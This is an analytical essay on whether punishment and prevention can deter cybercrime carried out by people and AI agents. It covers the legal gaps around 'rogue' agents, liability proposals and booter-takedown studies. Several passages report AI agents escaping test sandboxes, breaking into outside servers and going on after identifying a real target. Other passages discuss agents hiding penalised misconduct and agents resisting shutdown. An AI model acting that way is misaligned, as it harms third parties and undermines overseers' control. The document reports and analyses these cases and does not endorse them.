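Campedelli asks whether theories of crime made for humans can explain harm that arises between machines. Deterring an agent itself has unusually specific requirements: the agent must anticipate the sanction before it acts, the sanction must take away something the agent's behaviour aims at, and the same agent must still exist to be punished. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds it unclear what punishment could mean for an agent without a body. If the authorities punish one agent's ID, someone can create a new instance with a new ID to commit the same crime.

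*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies to the objection that incentives can't work on agents because agents have no desires. It calls an agent goal-oriented if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes, a definition that doesn't require feelings. To address the problem of identity, it proposes a legal form called the A-corp, which would provide a definite entity to hold liable. The reply about incentives is sound but incomplete. An agent that needs money or computing power to finish its task will tend to avoid losing them, whether or not it feels the loss, but it could avoid the loss equally well by hiding what it did.

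There is some reason to expect penalised bots to hide their misconduct. *Deviant Machines* (2026) found nothing in the record of incidents that corresponds to an agent anticipating a sanction, but it reports two cases that resemble restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. The paper applies this to a proposal by Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor for deterrence-style measures against harm by autonomous AI. If the only available sanction is a penalty during training, the training may teach evasion unless developers keep the behaviour they penalise separate from the signals they monitor.

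*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) provides similar evidence from a simulated society of AI agents. The agent that received the most sanctions kept offending, and the paper suggests that deterring an agent may depend more on the goals people give it than on the consequences it faces.

Developers could, in principle, make an agent value something that punishment could take away. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains why this might backfire. An agent that valued its own money could come into conflict with the person it works for, and one that valued its freedom would have an incentive to resist being shut down. Shutdown is one of the main ways to stop a misbehaving agent, so making agents easier to punish could make them harder to control. I don't think a deterrent that may not work justifies that risk.

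*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists sanctions that authorities might impose on agents, such as disabling them, barring them from certain activities, confiscating their assets and destroying them. Some of these would protect the public without deterring anything, since an agent that can't run can't do harm. The paper also considers agents that treat the law as binding in itself and so comply even without sanctions. That would help with agents whose makers want them to obey the law, but a thief would choose an agent without that commitment.

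### Deterrence by denial

Deterrence by denial changes the other terms in the operator's calculation. Better defenses lower s, the share of attempts that succeed, and obstacles raise c, the cost of each attempt. Nye stresses that denial does not depend on attribution. Attackers have limited time and resources, and a target that uses these up becomes less attractive.

In the worked example, defenders would have to cut s from 1 percent to about 0.0115 percent, stopping nearly 99 of every 100 attacks that now succeed. Raising c to about $100 would have the same effect. Neither is easy, because a charge or delay worth $100 per attempt would also drive away honest users, and AI agents make attempts cheaper and adapt when one fails. One company's defenses also barely change the average across 10,000 targets, so the operator may concentrate on the others.

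Denial protects some victims even when it fails to deter the operator, a benefit the break-even figures don't include. If defenders only halve the success rate, the operator still makes $488,500 and launches the bot, but 50 victims lose money instead of 100. Raising p to 30 percent also leaves him with a profit, and all 100 attacks succeed before anyone arrests him. Locking him up may prevent his next campaign, but the threat of arrest did not deter this one.

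The cost of an attempt affects which targets a bot's operator attacks. If an attempt costs $1 and a success earns $10,000, any target with a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of success is worth attacking. If an attempt costs $50, the chance has to be better than 1 in 200. Raising the cost can therefore protect harder targets even when it doesn't put the operator out of business.

Nye expects good defenses to stop most unsophisticated attackers but not a determined military or intelligence agency. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* is more hopeful, arguing that effective defense together with a threat of punishment can influence whether those agencies consider an attack worthwhile.

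The case for combining prevention and punishment is clearer in the criminal example. Suppose defenders cut the success rate, s, to 0.1 percent. The campaign now makes $90,000 before punishment, so it is still profitable when the chance of punishment, p, is 0.3 percent. If police then raise p to 20 percent, the expected punishment becomes $100,000 and the operator can expect to lose $10,000. At the original success rate, the same policing would have left him $890,000 ahead. Prevention reduces the profit enough for a realistic punishment to outweigh it. Detection can help with both by interrupting attacks and supplying evidence, although blocking an attacker at once sometimes means learning less about who he is.

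### Penalties that pay for prevention

Penalties can also reduce harm without deterring any attacker, if they fall on the companies that can prevent it. Nye observes that poor security often harms the country more than the person or firm responsible. For example, leaving a test environment connected to the internet saves a company some trouble, but the resulting break-in harms someone else.

Suppose a check of the environment costs $20,000 and cuts the chance of a break-in from 5 percent to 1 percent, and a break-in does $2 million of damage to someone else. The check prevents $80,000 of expected harm, but a company that never pays for the damage has no financial reason to run the check. If the company is liable for all of the damage, the check saves it an expected $60,000, net of its cost, which gives the company a reason to run it even when nobody intended a crime.

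Certainty matters here too. If only one break-in in ten is discovered, the company's expected saving falls to $8,000 and the check is no longer worth its cost. A court could restore the incentive by multiplying the damages by ten, which is Becker's exchange of severity for certainty. This is more plausible with a large company than with a thief because the company can pay, though small operators may not be able to. Becker also argues that fines, apart from the cost of collecting them, only transfer money, whereas prison harms the prisoner and uses public money. A government could use the fines to compensate victims or fund defenses.

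*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes how the law might divide responsibility. Developers could have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law, companies that deploy agents could be liable for violations even when they are not at fault, and users could be obliged not to use illegal agents. Nye's suggestions are less direct. If companies had to report attacks accurately, insurers could price the risk of bad security practices, and careless companies would pay higher premiums before anything went wrong.

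Liability depends on evidence that the companies mostly hold. A penalty based on a developer's own transcripts gives the developer a reason to keep fewer transcripts or search them less thoroughly. The law would therefore need to require developers to keep records and report incidents, and to punish hiding an incident more heavily than the incident itself. *Guardrails Between Agents* proposes a shared record that each party can check for itself, so that a victim would not have to rely on the operator's account.

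## Court cases and statutes: whom the criminal law can reach

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), punishes people who break into computers on purpose. That includes thieves and foreign spies who use bots, though the spies may be hard to arrest. The law doesn't clearly cover an AI company whose agent breaks into a stranger's servers without being told to. In the second half of 2026, lawyers, senators and the FBI disagreed over what the law should do about such a company.

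### What prosecutors have to prove

For the offence that best fits a break-in, prosecutors must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, that he had no authorisation or exceeded it, and that he obtained information. Justice Department guidance quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also requires them to be ready to prove that he knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Someone who accesses a server by mistake has not committed this offence, however careless he was.

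In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a database in return for money. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for an improper reason. Similarly, the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would be hard to prosecute as hacking, because anyone was allowed to use the tip form.

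The Act does not always require intent to cause damage. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It spread much faster than he intended and crashed machines across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to get into the computers, and the law did not require that he also intend to damage them. Congress has since rewritten the damage offences, and one of them now covers reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional.

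Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that people have asked why OpenAI and Anthropic should be treated differently from Morris. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI gave its agents a test and tried, badly, to keep them inside a sandbox. Techdirt adds that no human decided to break in and that the agents did less damage than Morris's worm.

Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an agent that buys things for its users. Amazon told the company to keep the agent off its site and tried to block it, but Perplexity got round the block by not identifying the agent to Amazon's servers. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that order. On Techdirt's reading, the court held that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the Act, and the hard part is deciding which person. The ruling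 makes it difficult to argue that the agent itself is the hacker, but it does not settle what happens when an agent does something nobody asked for, because it came at an early stage of a civil case and Perplexity's agent was doing what its users had asked.

### Criminals and states

A person who commits a crime through a bot is still liable under the Act. Kenneth Schuchman, of Vancouver, Washington, pleaded guilty in 2019 to operating Satori, a botnet of hacked household devices based on Mirai's published code, and a judge sentenced him to 13 months in prison. He had intended the program to take over the devices, even though he hadn't picked each one himself. A German court gave Daniel Kaye a suspended sentence over the Deutsche Telekom outage, although he hadn't meant to knock the routers offline.

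AI agents make intent harder to prove when the operator's instructions are vague. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the goal, which the user still chooses, and the means, which the agent chooses. A thief who tells an agent to steal a company's customer records plainly intends a break-in, but one who tells it to make money, and never asks how, leaves less evidence of intent. American courts can partly address this through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats a person as knowing something if he believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. Prosecutors would not need the doctrine for the 2025 espionage operation, because people typed in the targets and approved the break-ins.

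According to the legal news site Above the Law, a June 2026 executive order directed the Justice Department to prioritise CFAA enforcement against anyone "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a further unlawful purpose. Rogue agents don't fit this description well, since they may have no unlawful purpose beyond the break-in.

The Act also covers hackers working for a foreign state, but their government won't hand them over. US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and have never brought them to trial. Such charges still make foreign travel risky. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in July 2025 when he flew to Milan. American prosecutors accuse him of hacking for Chinese intelligence. An AI agent that can run an operation with little supervision doesn't change the situation much, because the people behind it could already work from their own country.

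### The dispute over rogue agents

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for accountability before a Senate subcommittee on September 30. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents would produce something like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". American courts can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, so a company could face criminal charges if its staff had broken into Hugging Face for the company's benefit.

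But replacing the agent with an employee adds a person whose knowledge and intentions the law can attribute to the employer. It is far from clear that a court could do the same with an agent's written reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued, no person at Anthropic knew. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's view that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, may limit it. The employee comparison therefore works better as an argument for changing the law than as an interpretation of current law.

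Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Bailey also doubts that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Mondaq's legal analysis *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* reaches a similar conclusion about crimes that require a person to act "knowingly" or "willfully". In its examples, the people who trained or supervised the agent were at worst negligent, and negligence does not meet that standard.

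Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, thinks this excuse works only once. The first company whose agents broke out could say it hadn't known they would. After the second, third and fourth incident, Kajunju told Johnson, "we can't say that anymore".

There is some evidence for this. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. If that rate held and the runs were independent, a company that repeated the test 20 times could be about 99 percent sure that at least one run would exceed the limits. OpenAI also had a more specific warning, because agents had taken over one of its servers before it tightened the rules and resumed the tests.

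Even so, knowing that some run will probably go wrong is different from knowing about a particular intrusion. A construction firm that builds enough towers can be nearly certain that a worker will die, but courts ask whether it took reasonable precautions and do not treat it as having knowingly killed him. OpenAI apparently did not learn until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, that its agents had been inside Hugging Face, so prosecutors would have trouble showing that it knew at the time. Repeated incidents make a charge of recklessness much more convincing, but the CFAA requires intent for the access itself.

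FBI Director Kash Patel's approach to prosecution would not reach most cases involving rogue agents. At a congressional hearing in September, he said the bureau needed to pursue people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", the Associated Press reports. He did not think the government should punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. That rule is sensible for the developer of an open-weight model that a thief has modified, but it doesn't address a company whose own agents, running on its own machines, attack someone. Attorney General Todd Blanche took a broader position, saying the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

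*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that nobody had brought criminal charges over OpenAI's incidents by October 13. Prosecutors' reluctance may be part of the reason, along with the wording of the Act. The news site TechCrunch, quoted by Techdirt, suggested that prosecutors might be more willing to bring charges if the agents had hit critical infrastructure or had belonged to a Chinese company. If so, an American developer's risk of prosecution depends partly on luck and politics, so the developer has little guidance on how careful to be.

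### Britain and the UN convention

British law has a similar gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence if he makes a computer perform a function to gain access that he knows is unauthorised. Another section covers someone who is reckless about whether he will disrupt a computer, but he must still know that his act is unauthorised, so carelessness by an AI company would not be enough. The law works well enough against ordinary operators. A London court used it in 2019 to send Kaye to prison for 32 months for attacking Lonestar.

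The United Nations adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024 and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it, and far fewer had done so by the start of 2026. Members would have to outlaw unauthorised access "when committed intentionally", so the treaty would not close the gap for rogue agents either. It would mainly help police share evidence across borders and extradite suspects, which could make punishment more certain for criminals whose governments cooperate.

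Reed and colleagues find that regulators, who don't have to prove a crime, face a related problem. They examined British and EU rules on online platforms, data protection, finance and AI, and argue that regulators hold firms responsible on the assumption that those firms can foresee and control risks. With an agent, the developer knows the model's weaknesses, the company that adapts it knows the setting, and the user knows the task, but none of them knows all three. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each party knew, controlled and could have prevented. After the break-ins during Irregular's exercises, for example, a rule that blamed only Irregular or only the developers would give the other less reason to check the internet connection.

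### Lawsuits, consumer law and new offences

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared an AI developer to the owner of a tiger. He told the Associated Press that an owner who leaves the cage unlocked did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but is responsible for the missing lock. This is an argument from negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The common law is harsher and generally holds tiger owners liable for injuries even if they locked the cage. This rule is known as strict liability, and Ohm has urged Congress to apply it to AI developers.

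Most private lawsuits would rest on negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Customers could sue if a breach exposed their data, and shareholders could sue if it lowered the company's value.

Advocacy groups and the state of California have already gone to court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a suit that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed against OpenAI on September 29 under California's hacking law. That law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone or something to access it, so the plaintiffs don't need to show that OpenAI accessed a computer itself. They also rely on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without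 merit".

The new law prevents OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as an excuse, but the plaintiffs could still lose on this claim if a court decides that OpenAI did not knowingly cause the access. This may explain why later cases rely on broader laws. On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for unfair competition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order to change the companies' conduct. It lists, among other things, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and access to Georgia's paywalled vote count data.

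Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and that the company stonewalled state investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The suit uses the unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

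The fines might be small. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation. The total would be $200,000 if each of 80 escapes counted once, or $1.75 million if each of the roughly 700 agents that the complaint connects to the July incident counted once. Either total would be trivial for a large AI company, though the court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. A court order that dictated how OpenAI runs its tests would probably have more effect than the fines.

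Ohm told senators that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices. Deception is the easier claim because the FTC would have to show that a company's statements about its safeguards were misleading, not that anyone meant to hack. A deception claim would be less useful against a company that made no such statements.

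Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the start of October to change the CFAA. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would create criminal and civil liability for operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers who knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

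A "should have known" standard would allow a conviction without proof of what anyone at the company actually knew. Every leading developer now knows that its models can hack, so cases would depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A jury might have to decide whether it was reasonable for OpenAI to resume testing after one round of fixes. In a case about an open-weight model, it would have to decide what the developer owes the public after strangers have removed the safeguards. Prison seems excessive to me for an engineer who misjudged what was reasonable, when fines and damages could push the company to take the same care.

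Another bill, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, deals with civil liability. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by them could sue as they would over a faulty appliance, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). President Trump has preferred promises from AI companies, whose executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House on September 29. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Roll Call, but a victim could not sue over a breach of moral duty.

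### How often anyone is caught

A statute can cover an offender's conduct and still not deter him if he is unlikely to be arrested. The best-known estimate of the risk of arrest is from 2018, when Third Way, a Washington think tank, compared arrests with complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre. It estimated about three arrests per 1,000 reported incidents, and perhaps one per 2,000 incidents after allowing for victims who never report.

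Nobody has produced a well-established replacement estimate of the arrest rate, partly because US agencies still count cybercrime in different ways. The best estimate remains well below 1 percent per reported incident. The rate has probably fallen, since the FBI's centre received about 300,000 complaints in 2016 and 860,000 in 2024, and arrests would have had to nearly triple to keep pace. Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* gives one reason to expect little improvement. Local police have the training and money to pursue one case at a time, while automated crimes can reach millions of people at once.

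The usual figure of 0.3 percent measures how often an incident leads to an arrest. An individual operator's risk of arrest is higher, because one person can cause many incidents. Suppose each offender is responsible for 100. Then 1,000 incidents involve only ten offenders, and three arrests would catch 30 percent of the offenders. Nobody knows the true average, and the number of incidents per offender probably varies enormously between a teenager with a rented botnet and a professional gang.

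Ticket-buying bots are a cleaner test of enforcement because Congress passed a law specifically against them. The BOTS Act of 2016 prohibits bypassing the controls that ticket sellers use to limit purchases. It also prohibits reselling tickets bought this way if the reseller knew or should have known how they were obtained, much the same standard that Hawley and Murphy propose for developers. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years later, against three New York ticket brokers. The settlements totalled over $31 million, but the brokers could not pay the full amount and the agency accepted $3.7 million. It did not sue under the Act again until August 2025, when it sued a Maryland broker. A month later, it included a BOTS Act claim in a suit against Ticketmaster and its parent company.

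That makes only three rounds of enforcement in the first nine years, even though these brokers were businesses inside the United States, the offence was simple, and the government did not have to prove a crime. A broader definition of fault would therefore do little by itself for the victims of AI agents, because an agency also needs the staff and the will to bring cases.

### Two hackers who went to prison

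Ahmad Umar Agha belonged to the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that hacked in support of President Bashar al-Assad. In 2013 Agha hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account, which then carried a false report of explosions at the White House, and share prices fell for a few minutes. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Syrian Hacker Gets Prison Time in US* that a US court sentenced Agha to 42 months in October 2026 for this and other attacks, after more than a decade on the run. The case shows that the criminal law can sometimes reach hackers who work for a government's cause. But the sentence came thirteen years after the hijacking, and a person planning an attack may not give much weight to a punishment that far off.

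Cameron Wagenius was much easier to reach, since he was a US soldier. While stationed in South Korea, he worked with others to steal data from telecommunications companies, including call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers, and threatened to publish it. They used leaked passwords to get into cloud storage accounts that did not require a second proof of identity. In November 2024 he posted stolen call records online and demanded money, and federal agents arrested him within weeks. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 70 months and $294,978 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026).

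Money does little to explain his choices. Krebs (2026) reports in *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* that he and his partners tried to extort more than $1 million, but he made about $1,500 from selling stolen data. Prosecutors said that he also wanted status among criminal hackers, which would count as part of the gain in Becker's model. One of his posts suggested that he was retaliating for another hacker's arrest, so at least in that instance, police action had apparently provoked him instead of deterring him.

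Prosecutors now say that Schuchman, the Satori operator, helped Wagenius extort the companies. Krebs reports no charge against Schuchman over this and only one conviction, for the botnet. Of the other two alleged partners, Conor Moucka pleaded guilty in August 2026, and John Binns, an American living in Turkey, still faces charges. If the prosecutors are right about Schuchman, a prison term did not keep him out of cybercrime, though one case can't show whether sentences reduce attacks in general.

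In September 2025, while in jail awaiting sentencing, Wagenius also used other inmates' email accounts to ask an outside contact to put questions to a commercial AI tool. He wanted working code to exploit known flaws in Windows, and in some requests he pretended to be writing a book. He told the authorities that he meant to report weaknesses to the prison service, and the government found no evidence that he had exploited any.

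In that case, a man asked a chatbot for help; no AI agent carried out an attack. The same is true of a 2024 Tokyo case, in which a court gave a 25-year-old a suspended sentence for making malware with the help of generative AI. By early December 2026, there was no widely reported conviction for having an AI agent carry out an intrusion. Investigations often take years, so intrusions by agents in 2025 and 2026 may still lead to convictions. Until then, operators have only the older cases to judge how courts might treat them.

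## Measured effects of arrests, sentences and takedowns

Nobody can measure whether police action reduces most kinds of cybercrime, because nobody knows how many offences take place. Denial-of-service attacks for hire are an exception, because researchers have counted them weekly for years and can compare the numbers before and after the police act. Attacks fell by roughly 20 to 40 percent after the largest takedowns and recovered within about three months. Arrests and sentences on their own have had no consistent effect.

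### Counting attacks for hire

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. The customer enters a target and the booter's software launches the attack. Customers tend to be young, and most want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Some booters use botnets, and many use reflection. In a reflection attack, the booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim.

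The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs honeypots that imitate those servers. When a booter tries to use one, the honeypot records the victim's address without passing the attack on. It can't identify who ordered the attack, but gamers mostly play against people in their own country, so the victim's country is a rough guide to the customer's. Many booters also display a running total of their attacks as advertising. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) tested these totals for signs of fabrication and excluded one booter whose numbers were suspiciously round. The remaining totals dropped at the same times as the honeypot counts, which makes both more believable.

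### Five falls between 2016 and 2019

A seizure that affects customers worldwide leaves no untouched group to compare them with. Collier and colleagues therefore used an interrupted time series, which compares the attacks in each week with the number that earlier growth and the time of year would predict. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected attacks in week t) = a + b·t + season(t) + d·I(t)

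Here a sets the starting level, b is the weekly growth, and season(t) adjusts for the month and for Easter. I(t) is 1 in the weeks after an event and 0 otherwise, so d measures the event's apparent effect. Attacks grew by about 1 percent a week. For the FBI's action in December 2018, d was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were about 32 percent below the expected number.

| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration |
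|---|---|---:|---:|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter market | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man involved with the booter vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, then the largest booter | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author, and other actions | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizure of 15 booter domains, with three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

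The Webstresser figure is a worldwide average. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent over the same weeks, probably because customers were taking revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks had dropped significantly below the expected number, and found that each one matched a known event. Because they started from the falls, their results don't show how well a typical police action works. Their timeline has about a dozen events in the same period, and most were not followed by a significant fall. In April 2017, for example, a British court sentenced the operator of Titaniumstresser, a booter reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks, to 24 months, and attacks did not fall significantly. They did fall after the vDOS case, in which the man received a suspended sentence of 16 months, so the severity of the sentence doesn't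 explain the difference.

All three Christmases in the modelled period occur in weeks that the model assigns to an event, so there was no ordinary Christmas from which to estimate the holiday's own effect. This casts most doubt on the vDOS result, because that fall began on December 19 and lasted three weeks. A ten-week fall is much too long to be a holiday effect alone.

It is also hard to attribute the declines to the sentences because attacks fell more in some other countries than where the sentencing took place. After the vDOS sentencing in Britain, attacks fell by 20 percent there and by 37 percent in Russia. After the Mirai sentencing in the United States, they fell by 31 percent there and by 47 percent in Poland. In a later paper, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021), Collier and colleagues suspect that large booters had gone offline for unrelated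 reasons. They find no consistent effect of court cases in either paper.

Arrests did little better. The 2021 paper counts 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, were followed by no significant change, and the other two also took booters offline. Interviews with nine people who ran booters, and messages from 236 chat channels, suggest this was partly because the arrests barely changed how likely punishment seemed. Providers outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe from arrest, and customers thought they were too unimportant for the police to bother with. "The FBI has no control over France," one wrote. Nobody in the channels discussed sentences, and providers who heard of a conviction tended to assume that the offender had made a mistake they would avoid.

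### Why the large takedowns did more

The longest fall in the table came after HackForums removed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. The site's owner removed it after a phone call from an FBI agent. Nobody has since built a lasting replacement, and the trade has scattered into small chat channels. Closing whole forums would not necessarily help. Yue, Wang and Hui found in *See No Evil, Hear No Evil* that a 1 percent increase in discussion of denial-of-service attacks on HackForums was associated with 0.03 to 0.12 percent fewer attacks. Discussion of attacks may reduce them, while advertising may increase them.

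Booters also depend on one another. About 50 were active at any time, but only the top ten carried out many attacks, and smaller ones often resold capacity rented from the larger ones. One provider told Collier and colleagues that 70 percent of his attack power came from other sites. This is why the seizure of Webstresser briefly disrupted booters that the police hadn't touched.

In December 2018 the FBI closed two of the three largest booters, and some of the people who maintained servers for booters quit. New booters appeared after about a month but added few attacks. The attack totals that booters reported began growing again only in March 2019, when a seized booter came back under a similar name. By then the largest surviving booter had about 60 percent of the market.

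Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the same FBI action and reached a much less favorable conclusion. They examined traffic at an internet exchange and two internet providers, and bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looked like. Requests to some kinds of reflecting servers fell steeply, by more than 70 percent in one case. But traffic from those servers to victims didn't fall significantly, and neither did the number of systems under attack. One seized booter was running again within three days on a domain registered six months earlier, and the old customer login still worked.

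Collier and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Kopp's team compared only the 30 or 40 days on either side of the seizure, without adjusting for the season. The teams also counted different attacks. Kopp's count of systems under attack covered only attacks that used time servers and exceeded one gigabit per second. The honeypots recorded smaller attacks of many types, and most of the recorded drop was in attacks that used a different kind of server. Both results could therefore be right, in which case the takedown spared many people small attacks but did little for the victims of large ones.

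### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 US authorities seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues hosted the warning page on the seized domains for *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), so they could see who still tried to visit.

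Of the 48 booters in the December operation, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the May operation returned, after a median of 42 hours. Most of those that returned kept their name and changed the ending of the web address. The replacement sites received 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals had.

Four counts of attacks fell after the December seizures. Weekly attacks dropped from about 45,000 to 25,000 in the Cambridge honeypots and from 80,000 to 40,000 in another honeypot network. NETSCOUT, a security company, recorded a drop from 100,000 to 70,000 in the type of attack that booters favour, and the booters' own totals fell from 55 million to 45 million. Vu and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 20 to 40 percent. Their models, which adjust for season and trend, imply falls of about 40 percent in the honeypots and about 15 percent in the other two counts.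 All four counts recovered within about six weeks, and none fell significantly after the May seizures.

The effect may have lasted less than six weeks. Two of the four counts had also dropped significantly at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. If attacks run 20 to 40 percent below normal for six weeks, the takedown has prevented as many attacks as usually happen in one to two and a half weeks, or 2 to 5 percent of a year's total. Police could try to keep attacks down by repeating the operation every few weeks, but the May result suggests that the booters still operating by then were the hardest to discourage.

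The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks, survived both operations. The rest of the recovery came from new small services, so the market didn't concentrate as it had in 2018. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary of the research for a general audience, argues that even short disruptions are worthwhile during school holidays and at Christmas, when attacks are more common.

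Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also tried to make customers distrust the market by setting up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. These sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, mostly in a single burst around the end of December. Although HackForums users became more likely to mention a fear of arrest and largely stopped believing that booting was legal, the number of attacks recovered.

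### The search adverts

One of the most striking results came from the cheapest measure, a set of Google adverts that cost a few thousand pounds. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA used them to warn young people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on Britain had been growing, but the slope of the trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1 during the campaign. In the United States, where the adverts did not run, the slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8.

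Collier and colleagues called this "a clear and lasting reduction". Vu and colleagues, including all four earlier authors, write that the effect vanished shortly after the adverts stopped. The disagreement is mostly about the word "lasting". Attacks on Britain stayed level until August 2018, then spiked and began to grow again. The adverts appear to have halted growth for seven or eight months, but not to have reduced attacks below their starting level. That fits the idea that the adverts discouraged new customers, since established customers had no need to search for a booter.

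Police elsewhere copied the idea with less success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries. It used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in attacks on each country that ran adverts with the change over the same weeks in similar countries that didn't. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks rose by 30 percent during one campaign in the Netherlands and fell by 36 percent during one in Portugal.

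With seven tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one looks significant even if no campaign has any effect, so neither exception means much on its own. The study could also have missed a real effect. It estimated a 27 percent fall for Denmark, but the estimate was too uncertain to count as significant. In records from one booter, only 48 percent of the attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country, so Dutch adverts would have missed more than half of the customers.

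Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that British officers were visiting potential offenders at home during the NCA's campaign. The visits, or the visits and adverts together, may have produced the result. The evidence also comes from only one campaign in one country, so an unrelated change in Britain could have coincided with the campaign. The adverts are cheap enough to be worth trying again, but the evidence doesn't support expecting them to stop growth by themselves.

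### Treaties and displacement

There is some evidence that international cooperation reduces attacks. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that opened for signature in 2001, requires members to outlaw hacking and help one another investigate it. Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang studied denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to a summary by HKUST (2017), a Hong Kong university, attacks fell by an average of 11.8 percent in countries that enforced the convention, and by up to 68.7 percent in those that enforced all of it. Countries that opted out of some provisions saw no decline. It mattered, for example, whether a country opted out of preserving computer data for foreign investigators, which suggests that attackers care whether police can follow evidence across a border.

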